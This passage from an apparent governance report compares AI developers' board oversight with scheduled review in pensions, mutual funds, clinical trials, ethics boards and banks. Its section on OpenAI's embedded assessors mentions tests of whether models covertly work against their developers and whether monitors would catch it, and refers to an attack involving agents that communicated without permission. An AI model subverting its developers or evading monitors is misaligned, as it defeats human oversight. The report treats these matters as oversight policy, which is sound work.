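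Trahan's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that under the bill the federal government would take over the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois. Supporters of compulsory review would gain an audit requirement for developers nationwide, but a weak federal rule could replace Illinois's stronger one. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought Congress might combine the bill with others for a vote in December.

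These proposals mostly place duties on the company. Crowell & Moring counts strong corporate governance among the FRONTIER Act's principles, but the sponsors' summary describes requirements for developers and mentions no personal duties for directors. In a more modest proposal, the Investor Advisory Committee recommended in 2025 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, require listed companies to disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI. Investors would then learn whether a board had a safety committee, but the directors would not have to review anything.

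A law can affect directors through Delaware's duty of oversight even if it never mentions them. If Illinois requires an audit and the auditor warns the board in writing that employees are bypassing a safeguard, the directors have received a red flag from someone outside management. That would make it hard for them to claim later that they didn't know about the problem.

### What OpenAI's embedded assessors may see

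Embedded assessors are outside researchers who examine a developer's models and records from inside the company, often for weeks or months. Developers had previously used outside testers mainly to check the companies' own claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described assessments that would confirm or add evidence to claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. An assessor with wider access can also look for problems the company has not thought of.

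In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The details below come mostly from their announcements, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
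| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027; no public results on models used only internally |
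| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some of them |

This access is substantial. Apollo, for example, can study OpenAI's unreleased models, training data, the interventions staff made during training, and the behaviour that monitors flagged. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo found an attempt that OpenAI had missed, the company would have strong reason to reconsider how its staff use the model.

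Apollo also has much less access than an OpenAI employee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. In the Hugging Face case, some staff had noticed the agents' messages two months before the attack, and an assessor who could speak only to approved employees might never have met them.

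OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. But if an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team first, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which will probably make employees hesitate to report a manager's mistake.

Outside reviewers have also been short of time. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that the team had too much material to read and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or missed key details. Apollo's four months should allow people to read more of the evidence themselves.

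OpenAI and its assessors have agreed on rules for disputes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so. These are sensible protections for an honest assessor, but they depend on readers noticing a refusal and treating it as a warning, since Apollo cannot make OpenAI hand over the evidence.

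Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI believe the company has retreated from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for two outside evaluators after the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more reluctant to speak to assessors. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point about access.

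Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a board, this is the more important gap. Schuett distinguishes audits of a model from audits of compliance and of a company's governance. The four assessments mainly concern models, tests and monitors. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closest to checking OpenAI's practices, because it would include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model. The announced terms provide for public reports and for findings that OpenAI's researchers can use, but do not appear to guarantee the SSC the assessors' full findings. If directors receive only the public version, which managers will have redacted, they will know less than those managers about the company's problems.

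Anthropic made its pledge first, and its policy already provides for external reviewers and a yearly check of its procedures. Its embedded evaluators could add to this oversight if they examined how managers made decisions as well as how the model behaved, and if they sent their findings to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Box-ticking and auditors who depend on the company

Critics of compulsory audits worry that companies will learn to produce the right documents without changing their decisions. A developer could hold every meeting the law required, record that its directors had "considered" the risks, and release the same model on the same day as it would have without the review. An auditor checking its records would find nothing missing. The additional paperwork would also take time from the people who test models, and it would be harder for a small company to absorb than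 a large one.

Supporters reply that a good audit tests what people do. An auditor can choose ten evaluations at random and check whether monitors were running, or try to get a model past a safeguard that managers call reliable. Desai adds that the audit report should state what the auditor left out, so that nobody mistakes a narrow test for general approval. These points answer much of the objection, but a developer can follow proper procedure and still make a reckless decision. An audit that covers only compliance would miss this, so the law would also have to let auditors judge the remaining risk.

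Even an auditor who judges risk may soften bad news to keep a client, since companies usually choose and pay their auditors. An assessor may also have a conflict of interest if it might one day sell itself to the company it examines. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire has some independence, but the possibility of a sale could still influence an assessor.

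The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers. The government could take away a verifier's licence for poor work, so an indulgent verifier would risk its whole business to please one client. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. The threat of losing a licence works best for failures that are common and visible. A verifier could approve weak safeguards for years before a rare catastrophe exposed the mistake. Fathom wants the bill to let the government push companies to fix weaknesses earlier, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. The law could also have a public body choose the auditor and collect the fee from the developer, although the auditor would still need access to whatever the developer would prefer to hide.

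### Rules that age and boards that give way

AI changes faster than legislators can amend a statute. If a 2024 law had required developers to run particular tests, they might still be running those tests even after every new model passed them easily. Testers would spend time on old dangers and have less for new ones, such as hundreds of agents communicating without permission.

The FRONTIER Act would set adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk as a general standard and let verifiers improve their methods. The National Law Review makes a similar point: a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model. Auditors can also repeat their tests more often than lawmakers revise a law. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and the certification company AIUC that retests AI agents every quarter.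 The drawback of a flexible standard is that somebody has to decide what "adequate" means. If verifiers compete for clients, some may do so by being lenient, and the government would need enough experts of its own to notice.

A different objection is that better reports are of little use to a board that cannot act on them. OpenAI's board had clear authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was reinstated within five days. Even with an excellent audit required by law, directors might still face investors who want a release and employees who threaten to resign.

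A legal duty would partly change that confrontation, because employees who can demand that a board reverse its own choice can't reasonably demand that it break the law. If a regulator receives the same audit, the directors are no longer the only people who know about the danger. Directors also have powers that auditors lack, such as replacing the chief executive, so leaving them out would give up the strongest powers inside the company. If an auditor reports a serious problem, a statute could require managers to suspend the release until the board's committee has given its reasons in writing, and to send those reasons to the regulator.

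## Scheduled review for named beneficiaries: pensions and investment funds

For decades, American law has required the kind of repeated review that some people now want for AI. The managers of a company pension plan must keep re-examining its investments, and the directors of a mutual fund must vote every year on whether to keep the firm that runs it. These reviewers have an advantage over an AI developer's board because they know whose money they are looking after and can measure how well it is doing.

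### The duty to keep monitoring pension investments

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers most private employers' pension plans in the United States. The people who run a plan are fiduciaries for its members, and the Act, as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Clarifies ERISA Fiduciary's Duty of Prudence*, requires them to act with the care and skill of a prudent person who knows the field, "under the circumstances then prevailing". The Supreme Court had to decide whether this duty applies only when they choose an investment or for as long as they keep it.

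In a 401(k) plan, fiduciaries typically choose a menu of funds, and employees divide their savings among them. Edison International, a California power company, put three mutual funds on its menu in 1999 and three more in 2002. The National Law Review's *401(k) Plan Investment Committee Best Practices After Tibble v. Edison* explains that all six were "retail" class, although an otherwise identical "institutional" class with lower fees was available. On $100,000 growing at 5% a year, an extra fee of a quarter of a percentage point costs the saver about $12,000 over 20 years.

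A group of employees sued in 2007. ERISA has a six-year time limit, so the lower courts held that the claims about the 1999 funds came too late. On that reasoning, employees could no longer challenge an overpriced fund once it had been on the menu for six years, even though they were still paying for it.

In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Mann's *Opinion analysis* (2015) quotes Justice Stephen Breyer's statement that a trustee must "systematically consider all the investments of the trust at regular intervals". This duty is separate from the duty to choose investments well at the outset. According to SCOTUSblog's *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), employees can bring a claim within six years of a failure to monitor, however old the investment is.

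A choice that was prudent when made can therefore become a breach. Suppose a small plan has $2 million to put into a fund whose cheaper class is open only to investors with $10 million. The retail class is the best it can get. Five years later the plan has $15 million in the fund. Nothing has gone wrong with the fund, but the employees are paying too much because the fiduciaries never checked whether the plan now qualifies for the lower fee.

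By the time of the hearing, Edison accepted that it had to monitor its investments. It argued that it needed to re-evaluate them only after a significant change, while the employees wanted continuing supervision regardless. Mann observes that the Court did not settle this disagreement. Littler's *Supreme Court Rules Plan Fiduciaries Owe Fiduciary Duty Periodically* adds that the Court did not specify how often or how thoroughly fiduciaries must review a plan. The Court also did not decide whether Edison had broken its duty, though a federal judge in California ruled in 2017 that it had.

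Business groups had asked the Court to keep the earlier cut-off. According to the summary of their brief in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Tibble v. Edison International, et al* (2015), they argued that a fixed date reduces uncertainty for employers, discourages weak claims brought to force a settlement, and saves money on lawyers that could go to benefits. This is a reasonable argument for limiting disputes about what someone knew in 1999, but a weak one for leaving an overpriced fund in place, since the fiduciaries can check today's fees without knowing anything about 1999.

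In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court considered another defence, that members could have chosen something better. Northwestern's plans offered over 400 options, according to Snell & Wilmer's *More is Not Always Better* (2022). Employees complained of excessive record-keeping fees, a confusing range of options, and retail-class funds that had cheaper but otherwise identical versions. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had dismissed the case because the plans also offered the low-cost funds the employees preferred.

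The justices unanimously sent the case back. Fiduciaries must judge each investment for themselves, and they breach their duty if they fail to remove an imprudent one within a reasonable time, even if the plan also offers good ones. The Court found that the lower court had asked the wrong question, not that Northwestern had done anything wrong. By the same reasoning, a developer could not justify keeping a dangerous model on sale by pointing out that customers could choose a safer one.

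### A valuation every three years in Britain

In a British defined-benefit scheme, the employer promises pensions that depend on salary and length of service, so the trustees need to know whether the scheme has enough money to pay them. The Pensions Act 2004 requires the trustees to obtain a full valuation every year from an actuary, a specialist in long-term financial risk. They can leave up to three years between valuations if they obtain a shorter report in each intervening year.

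Suppose the actuary finds £900 million of assets against £1 billion of promised pensions. The trustees then have to draw up a recovery plan, normally with the employer's agreement. The employer could close the £100 million gap by paying an extra £20 million a year for five years, before counting any investment returns. The trustees have 15 months from the valuation date to finish the valuation and the plan. They send the plan to the Pensions Regulator, which can intervene if the trustees and the employer cannot agree.

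A shortfall of £100 million is harder to ignore than a general impression that the scheme is a little weak. But the figure depends on assumptions, because the actuary has to convert payments due decades from now into a sum today. A payment of £1 million due in 20 years counts as about £456,000 if the trustees assume investments will earn 4% a year, but only £377,000 at 5%. An employer short of cash therefore has an incentive to argue for 5%, which makes the shortfall look smaller. A developer that chooses its own safety tests can similarly improve the result without improving the model. Pension trustees at least have an agreed unit, money, and must write down their assumptions.

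### Why a fund's contract with its adviser expires

A mutual fund pools the savings of many investors and often has no employees. A separate firm, the investment adviser, creates the fund, selects its directors and manages its money for a fee. The directors negotiate that fee with the adviser that selected them. In practice they can rarely move the fund to another adviser, as the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *Jones v. Harris Associates L.P.* (2010).

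Knickle (2012), in *The Mutual Fund's Section 15(c) Process*, describes what the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found when it examined mutual fund boards in 1966. Independent directors relied on colleagues from the adviser for guidance. They had little time, were paid little and received too little information, especially about the adviser's contract. They also could not credibly threaten to end that contract. Lack of time and dependence on insiders are also weaknesses of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

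Congress strengthened the Investment Company Act in 1970. Section 15 of the act, which stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, now has these main rules:

- The adviser needs a written contract that shareholders have approved and that describes its pay precisely.
- After two years, the contract continues only if the board or the shareholders approve it at least once a year.
- A majority of the directors who have no interest in the adviser must also approve any renewal, in person, at a meeting called for that purpose. A shareholder vote cannot replace theirs.
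- Directors must request and evaluate the information they reasonably need to judge the contract, and the adviser must supply it.
- The board or the shareholders can end the contract at any time without penalty, on no more than 60 days' notice.
- The contract ends automatically if the adviser assigns it to someone else.

The last rule is the strictest form of event-triggered review, since a new adviser must obtain its own approval rather than inherit the old one's. Section 15 also forbids directors to consider the price paid for an adviser when they evaluate its contract. A buyer who overpaid might want higher fees to recover the money, but the fund's investors aren't responsible for the overpayment. OpenAI's mission-only rule similarly excludes a financial consideration from directors' decisions, though that consideration is much harder to separate from the others they weigh.

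The law sets looser requirements for who sits on the board. The act lets people with an interest in the adviser hold up to 60% of the seats. To use various exemptions, a fund needs a majority of independent directors on its board. In 2004 the SEC tried to raise this to 75% and require an independent chair, but a federal court struck down both requirements. Thomson Reuters' *SEC adopts amendments to reflect court vacated fund governance requirements* gives July 2006 as the date they lapsed. The SEC did not remove them from its rulebook until August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Makes Technical Amendments to Investment-Company Governance Standards* (2026).

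The requirement to meet in person is also being challenged. PolicyRisk's *Harbor Funds Push for Zoom-Approved Investment Deals Over Meetings* (2026) reports that Harbor Funds asked the SEC in February for permission to approve agreements with sub-advisers remotely. Remote approval would save travel and time, and a director can read a report just as carefully at home, but it would also make it easier to approve a contract in a few minutes between other calls.

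### What the directors weigh

*Gartenberg v. Merrill Lynch*, a 1982 appeals court case about a money market fund, gave directors their standard list of questions. Shareholders can sue an adviser under section 36(b) of the act for breaching its fiduciary duty over fees. In *Gartenberg* the court asked whether the fee fell within the range that two independent parties would have negotiated. It considered these factors:

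1. The nature and quality of the adviser's services.
2. The adviser's costs and the profit it makes from the fund.
3. Economies of scale, meaning the savings for the adviser as the fund grows, since managing $2 billion rarely costs twice as much as managing $1 billion.
4. "Fall-out" benefits, which are the indirect gains an adviser gets from its relationship with the fund.
5. The fees that similar funds pay.
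6. The independence, expertise and care of the directors who approved the fee.

The Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Jones*, a suit by shareholders in three funds that Harris Associates managed. The Seventh Circuit had rejected the suit, reasoning that thousands of funds compete for investors and that an adviser need only be honest about its fee. Judge Richard Posner, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that Harris charged its captive funds more than twice what it charged independent ones.

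Justice Samuel Alito's opinion for a unanimous Supreme Court ties the strictness of a court's review to the quality of the board's. If independent directors had the relevant facts and considered them, a judge should give their decision on the adviser's fee considerable weight, even if she would have weighed the facts differently. If their process was poor or the adviser hid something important, she must examine the fee more closely, which gives advisers a reason to tell directors the truth. Shareholders still have to prove that the fee was so disproportionately large that honest bargaining could not have produced it.

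Alito also warned judges not to rely too heavily on what other advisers charge, because those fees may not come from real bargaining either. If they don't, the whole industry may be overcharging. The same warning applies to the marginal risk analysis in Anthropic's policy, because Anthropic's competitors may not have taken enough care either.

### The compliance officer's yearly report

Since 2003, SEC rule 38a-1 has required a second annual review to check whether a fund and the firms that serve it obey securities law. Under *§ 270.38a–1* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the fund must check at least once a year that its written procedures are adequate and effective. It must also appoint a chief compliance officer, who sends the board a written report every year. The report covers changes to the procedures and every significant compliance problem since the last report. A weakness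 in the design of a procedure counts as a problem even if nobody has broken the law.

The rule also protects the officer who writes the report. The board, including a majority of its independent directors, must approve the officer's appointment, pay and removal. The officer meets the independent directors separately at least once a year. Employees of the fund or the adviser may not pressure or mislead the officer. The fund must keep the annual reports for at least five years.

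Jonas Schuett's proposal for an internal auditor at AI developers would give directors help similar to what a fund's compliance officer provides, though the compliance officer has a narrower job. She can tell directors whether the adviser followed the rules, but a fund can obey every rule and still charge too much. Fund boards also need the contract renewal review because it deals with excessive fees.

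### One year at an imaginary fund

An imaginary stock fund holds $2 billion of investors' money and pays a fee of 0.70%, or $14 million a year. Its contract expires on 31 December. When the board last negotiated the fee, the fund held $1 billion and paid $7 million a year.

In March the compliance officer delivers her annual report and then meets the independent directors without the adviser present. She tells them that the adviser twice reported trades late and has since changed its procedure. They ask her to test the new procedure before autumn.

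In June the independent directors' lawyer sends the adviser a list of questions based on the *Gartenberg* factors. The adviser answers in August with several hundred pages on performance, staffing, costs and competitors' fees. The directors notice that it has left out the fees it charges pension clients for a similar portfolio, and they ask again. The adviser sends the figures in September and explains that a mutual fund needs more work because investors buy and sell its shares every day.

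The independent directors meet alone in October. The fund's growth has doubled the fee from $7 million to $14 million, but the adviser's costs have risen only from $5 million to $6 million, so its annual profit has gone from $2 million to $8 million. The directors propose a lower rate of 0.60% on assets above the first $1 billion, which would reduce the fee to $13 million and save investors $1 million a year.

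The adviser first offers to cut the rate only above $3 billion, a size the fund may never reach. The directors refuse, and the adviser accepts their proposal in early November. At an in-person board meeting later that month, the independent directors vote separately to renew the contract for a year, and the minutes record which facts persuaded them. Without that vote by 31 December, the adviser could no longer have lawfully managed the fund under the contract.

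### Whether the annual vote changes anything

Real boards have strong reasons to be less persistent. Investors choose a fund largely for its manager, and a board that dismissed the adviser would have to find another firm quickly, persuade shareholders to approve it and explain the disruption. In ordinary years, directors can realistically only renew the contract as it stands or renew it on better terms. Boards very rarely replace an adviser against its wishes.

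The economists Jerold Warner and Joanna Shuang Wu reported in 2011 that advisory fee rates at American stock funds moved in both directions. Increases tended to follow good performance, and cuts tended to follow growth in a fund's assets. The cuts fit the idea that directors make advisers share economies of scale with investors. But they do not prove that the directors' annual vote caused the cuts, since an adviser might lower its rate anyway to attract investors.

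Critics think most votes are a formality. Knickle cites *The Economist*'s complaint in 2003 that fund boards tend to rubber-stamp advisers' contracts. Posner's comparison in *Jones* supports this view, because a board that bargained hard should not pay double what independent clients pay. Some of the gap may reflect extra work, such as handling daily purchases and withdrawals and meeting heavier regulation. American funds held over $9.6 trillion in 2008, so even a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in fees would have come to almost $10 billion a year.

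Lawsuits have done little to lower fees. No shareholder appears to have won a judgment at trial under section 36(b) in more than fifty years. Advisers won trials over AXA funds in 2016, Hartford funds in 2017 and BlackRock funds in 2019. The Seventh Circuit ruled for Harris again in 2015, five years after the Supreme Court's decision. Knickle concludes that private suits have mainly refined the information directors evaluate. Better information alone would help an AI developer's board a good deal. But verdicts alone cannot establish whether fees are generally fair or whether shareholders face too heavy a burden of proof, and they leave out the suits that settled.

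### What a safety review could borrow

Pension and fund reviewers can be specific because they have a known beneficiary. A fund director deciding whether a fee is good for investors does not also have to consider the adviser's employees, its competitors or the country. Duties to the public at large are harder to define. Other people can also check the reviewers' answer when the result is measurable. Edison's employees could compare two fees for the same fund without access to any confidential discussion. No comparable figure exists for the risk that a model will help someone attack a hospital.

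An expiry date is easier to transfer to AI than a standing duty to review. Edison's retail funds stayed on the menu until somebody acted, so employees kept paying for them while the fiduciaries did nothing. An investment adviser's contract would have lapsed in the same situation. When an arrangement ends unless the board renews it, the party that wants it to continue has a reason to bring the board the information it needs. Without an expiry date, managers who hope directors won't revisit a decision have no such reason.

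Suppose a developer's board allows 50 employees to use an unreleased model until 31 March. Before that date, managers have to show how employees used it, what the monitors detected and whether access has spread to automated agents. If they send nothing, access ends. The expiry date means that managers have to raise the subject, provide the evidence and win a vote to continue, whereas under an open-ended permission a director who was worried about the model would have to put it on the agenda, ask for the evidence and persuade a majority to stop.

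The fund industry also shows how the default can become ineffective. Everyone expects renewal because a fund is not expected to be left without a manager. If a developer had built its engineering around a model, or a million customers relied on it, directors would feel the same pressure to renew, however weak the evidence. A board can reduce that pressure by preparing an option between renewal and serious disruption, such as cutting access back to the original 50 employees or returning customers to the previous model.

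Directors would also have to set expiry dates only on permissions to take risks, which can safely lapse, and not on safeguards. If a filter against requests for biological weapons needed renewal each year and the board missed the date, the model would lose the filter and become more dangerous. An expiry date also does not help once a model's weights are public.

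## Scheduled review for public safety: trials, research ethics, banks and nuclear plants

Investors who distrust a mutual fund's directors can sell their shares, but patients in a drug trial, depositors at a bank and people living near a nuclear plant rely on reviewers they did not choose and usually could not name. Mistakes in these fields are also harder to undo than an excessive fee. Regulators and researchers have therefore worked out in some detail who should examine the evidence, when they should do so, and what findings should lead them to stop the activity.

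### Data monitoring committees

In many clinical trials, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is taking the new drug and who is taking a placebo. This keeps their hopes from influencing the results, but it also hides some kinds of harm. If a 70-year-old participant has a heart attack, her doctor cannot tell whether the drug caused it. Somebody has to compare the number of heart attacks in the two groups while the trial is still running.

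In clinical trials, a data monitoring committee carries out scheduled safety reviews. University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2023) describes a typical committee as three to nine outside experts, including one or two statisticians and an ethicist, who meet once or twice a year. The US Food and Drug Administration requires a committee only for some emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, but strongly recommends one whenever participants are at risk of death or serious illness.

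The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, usually appoints and pays the committee's members. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), members should have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. The FDA also warns against defining independence too strictly, because the researchers who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that make drugs for it.

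Members of a trial's monitoring committee agree on a written charter before they see any results, ideally before the first patient joins. The charter sets the meeting schedule, the data members will receive and the recommendations they can make. The sponsor may attend an open session about matters such as recruitment. Only the members and the statistician who prepared the analysis attend the closed session, where the members compare the two groups. The statistician should be independent of the sponsor, so that the sponsor's managers do not write the report the committee relies on. OpenAI has disclosed no equivalent for its Safety and Security Committee.

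The committee may advise the sponsor to continue, lower the dose, exclude patients at special risk, tell participants about a new danger, suspend enrolment or stop the trial, but the sponsor makes the final decision. The University of Washington says that sponsors almost always accept the advice. A sponsor that refused would have to defend its choice later, since the FDA can ask for the committee's records after the trial ends.

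### Why the limit is stricter at early looks

Each planned examination of the results is called an interim look. Frequent looks protect patients, but they also raise the risk of a false alarm. Statisticians summarise the difference between two groups as a z-score, which is the size of the difference relative to what chance alone would typically produce. If a drug has no effect, a single look has a 5% chance of finding a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction. With five equally spaced looks and the same limit each time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 14.2%, and with ten looks to 19.3%. A committee that kept looking forever would eventually see a "significant" effect in a useless drug.

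Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979. They set a very high limit at the first look and lowered it as the data accumulated. The limit at look number *i* is a constant divided by the square root of *i*. For five looks the constant is 4.562, so the limit at the fourth look is 4.562 divided by 2, or 2.281.

| Look | Share of the data | z-score needed to stop | Probability of such a result if the drug has no effect |
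|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.562 | 0.0000025 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.226 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.634 | 0.0042 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.281 | 0.0113 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.040 | 0.0207 |

Each probability in the last column is for a single look and one direction, such as benefit. Over all five looks, the chance of a false alarm in that direction is 2.5%.

The limit is stricter for early results because a handful of patients can change them. A large effect can still cross it. In a trial of the drug AZT, 13 babies born to treated mothers had HIV, compared with 40 in the placebo group, for a z-score of 4.03. Under the schedule above, that score would have fallen short of the limit at the first look but crossed it at any later one. The method requires few extra participants because the final limit is close to the ordinary 1.96. In an exercise from the University of Athens, a trial with five looks needs only about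 3% more participants than a trial with one.

Committees can set different thresholds for stopping a trial because of benefit or harm. The FDA says it is usually appropriate to require less proof of harm than of benefit.

### The Women's Health Initiative hormone trial

In the early 1990s, many doctors believed that hormone pills protected older women from heart disease. Studies that followed women who had chosen to take hormones suggested that their risk was 40% to 50% lower. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested the belief in a trial of 16,608 mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79. About half took estrogen plus progestin and the rest took a placebo. The researchers planned to follow them for an average of eight and a half years, with a review of the data every six months.

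*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the monitoring committee prepared. Statisticians invented sets of interim results, some better than expected and some worse, and asked each member whether they would stop the trial. The answers helped shape the stopping rules. The committee would consider stopping for harm if one disease crossed its limit and a "global index" also indicated harm. The index counted women who had suffered at least one serious event from a fixed list, so that a rise in one disease would not end the trial if the pills prevented more illness than they caused.

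The looks then went as follows:

- Autumn 1997: the formal looks began.
- August 1998: another trial reported that the same pills increased heart trouble in the first year among women who already had heart disease. The Initiative's own data hinted at a similar early harm. Its main statistic gave little weight to the first years, because the designers had expected the pills to act slowly, so the committee asked for a second statistic that counted every year equally.
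- Late 1999: after five looks, the committee saw small but consistent increases in heart and circulatory disease. No single disease had crossed its limit.
- Spring 2000 and spring 2001: at the committee's direction, the investigators told participants about the increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. The trial went on because the overall balance was still uncertain.
- 31 May 2002: at the tenth look, breast cancer had crossed its limit.

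The table shows the main results at the tenth look. A negative z-score means that the hormone group did worse.

| Event | Hormones (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) | z-score | Limit for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 160 | 116 | −3.19 | −2.32 |
| Coronary heart disease | 160 | 119 | −1.23 | −3.25 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | −2.33 | −3.25 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 66 | 31 | −2.17 | −3.25 |
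| Hip fracture | 42 | 61 | +1.89 | −3.25 |
| Colorectal cancer | 41 | 63 | +2.73 | −3.25 |
| Global index | 713 | 592 | −1.62 | −1.00 |

Lung clots had more than doubled without crossing their limit. The committee was watching seven outcomes besides breast cancer, and each added a chance of a false alarm, so the plan divided the permitted error among them. The limit for breast cancer was easier to cross because the designers had named it in advance as the main danger.

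Before the meeting, the statisticians had analysed two more months of data to check that the result was not a fluke. The breast cancer score moved closer to zero, to −2.92, but was still beyond the limit. The committee unanimously recommended stopping, and the institute's director, who was in the room, accepted the recommendation. The researchers submitted their results to a journal five days later. In July they published the results and wrote to all 27,000 women in this trial and a parallel one.

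The harm was far too small for any one doctor to notice. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) estimated that for every 10,000 women taking the pills for a year, there were eight extra cases each of breast cancer, stroke and lung clots, and seven extra cases of heart disease. There were also six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures, and death rates did not differ.

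Some researchers still dispute the breast cancer finding. *Progesterone from ovulatory menstrual cycles is an important cause of breast cancer* calls the original increase small and not statistically significant. The increase was of borderline significance by the simpler method that the investigators used for publication. But longer follow-up supports the committee. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* cites a 28% higher rate of invasive breast cancer, with a margin of error from 11% to 48%.

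According to Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, in *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative*, the committee spent several years deliberating over the unexpected harm to the heart. This was partly because the main statistic was based on the assumption that early differences were probably due to chance. Setting a rule in advance keeps reviewers from bending it later, but it also locks in any mistakes its designers made. This committee could ask for a better statistic because its plan was only a guide to its judgement.

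The parallel trial, which tested estrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, is an even clearer example. In November 2003 the score for stroke was −2.54, just short of the limit of −2.79, and the committee could not agree whether to continue. The institute convened a separate group to review the results and stopped the trial in February 2004, although no disease's score had crossed its limit.

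### Yearly review by research ethics boards

A research ethics board, known in American law as an institutional review board, has to approve most studies on people before they begin. It includes scientists, at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no other tie to the institution. Once a study is under way, the board checks whether the risks are still reasonable and whether participants have the information they need. It normally sees only results combined across treatment groups, so it cannot detect a difference between them as a monitoring committee can.

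HHS, the US health department, requires research ethics boards to re-examine a study "at intervals appropriate to the degree of risk", and at least once a year. Where this rule applies, approval expires unless the board renews it in time. If it expires, researchers must generally stop the study, except where stopping would harm participants already under treatment. The board can also suspend a study between reviews.

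For decades, the yearly review rule covered much harmless work. A sociologist with an approved questionnaire about commuting had to renew that approval every year, as did a medical team that had finished treating patients and was only analysing their records. These renewals took time that boards could have spent on riskier studies. A revised federal rule, which took full effect in January 2019, removed the requirement for most of them. Michigan State University's summary lists two main groups that no longer need yearly review. The first is studies that qualify for a faster form of review, most of which pose minimal risk. The second is studies that have only to analyse data or collect results from patients' ordinary care.

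Research ethics boards can still require a yearly review of low-risk studies, but they must record the decision. Researchers must still report unexpected problems and ask before changing a study, so review of low-risk studies is now triggered by these events rather than by a schedule. Cedar Crest College notes that some federal agencies, including the FDA, did not align their rules with this change.

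The reform makes sense for a questionnaire, whose risk doesn't grow over time. But an AI model that a developer has classed as low-risk can become more dangerous later if its tools or users change.

### Risk committees at large banks

A bank's shareholders can gain from risks that endanger its depositors' money. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, Congress told the US Federal Reserve to require large banking groups to have a board risk committee. Since a 2018 change in the law, the requirement has applied to groups with at least $50 billion in assets.

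The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY sets requirements for risk committees at large banking groups. The chair must be an independent director who has not worked for the group in the previous three years, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large financial firm. The committee must meet at least quarterly and record its decisions. At the largest groups, it must be a separate committee that oversees only risk and reports directly to the full board.

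Large banking groups must also have a chief risk officer who reports to both the committee and the chief executive, so she can go straight to the directors, as an internal auditor can in the three lines model. Her pay must be consistent with assessing risk objectively, so the bank should not reward her for the profits of the traders she monitors. An AI developer could easily write the same terms for its head of safety.

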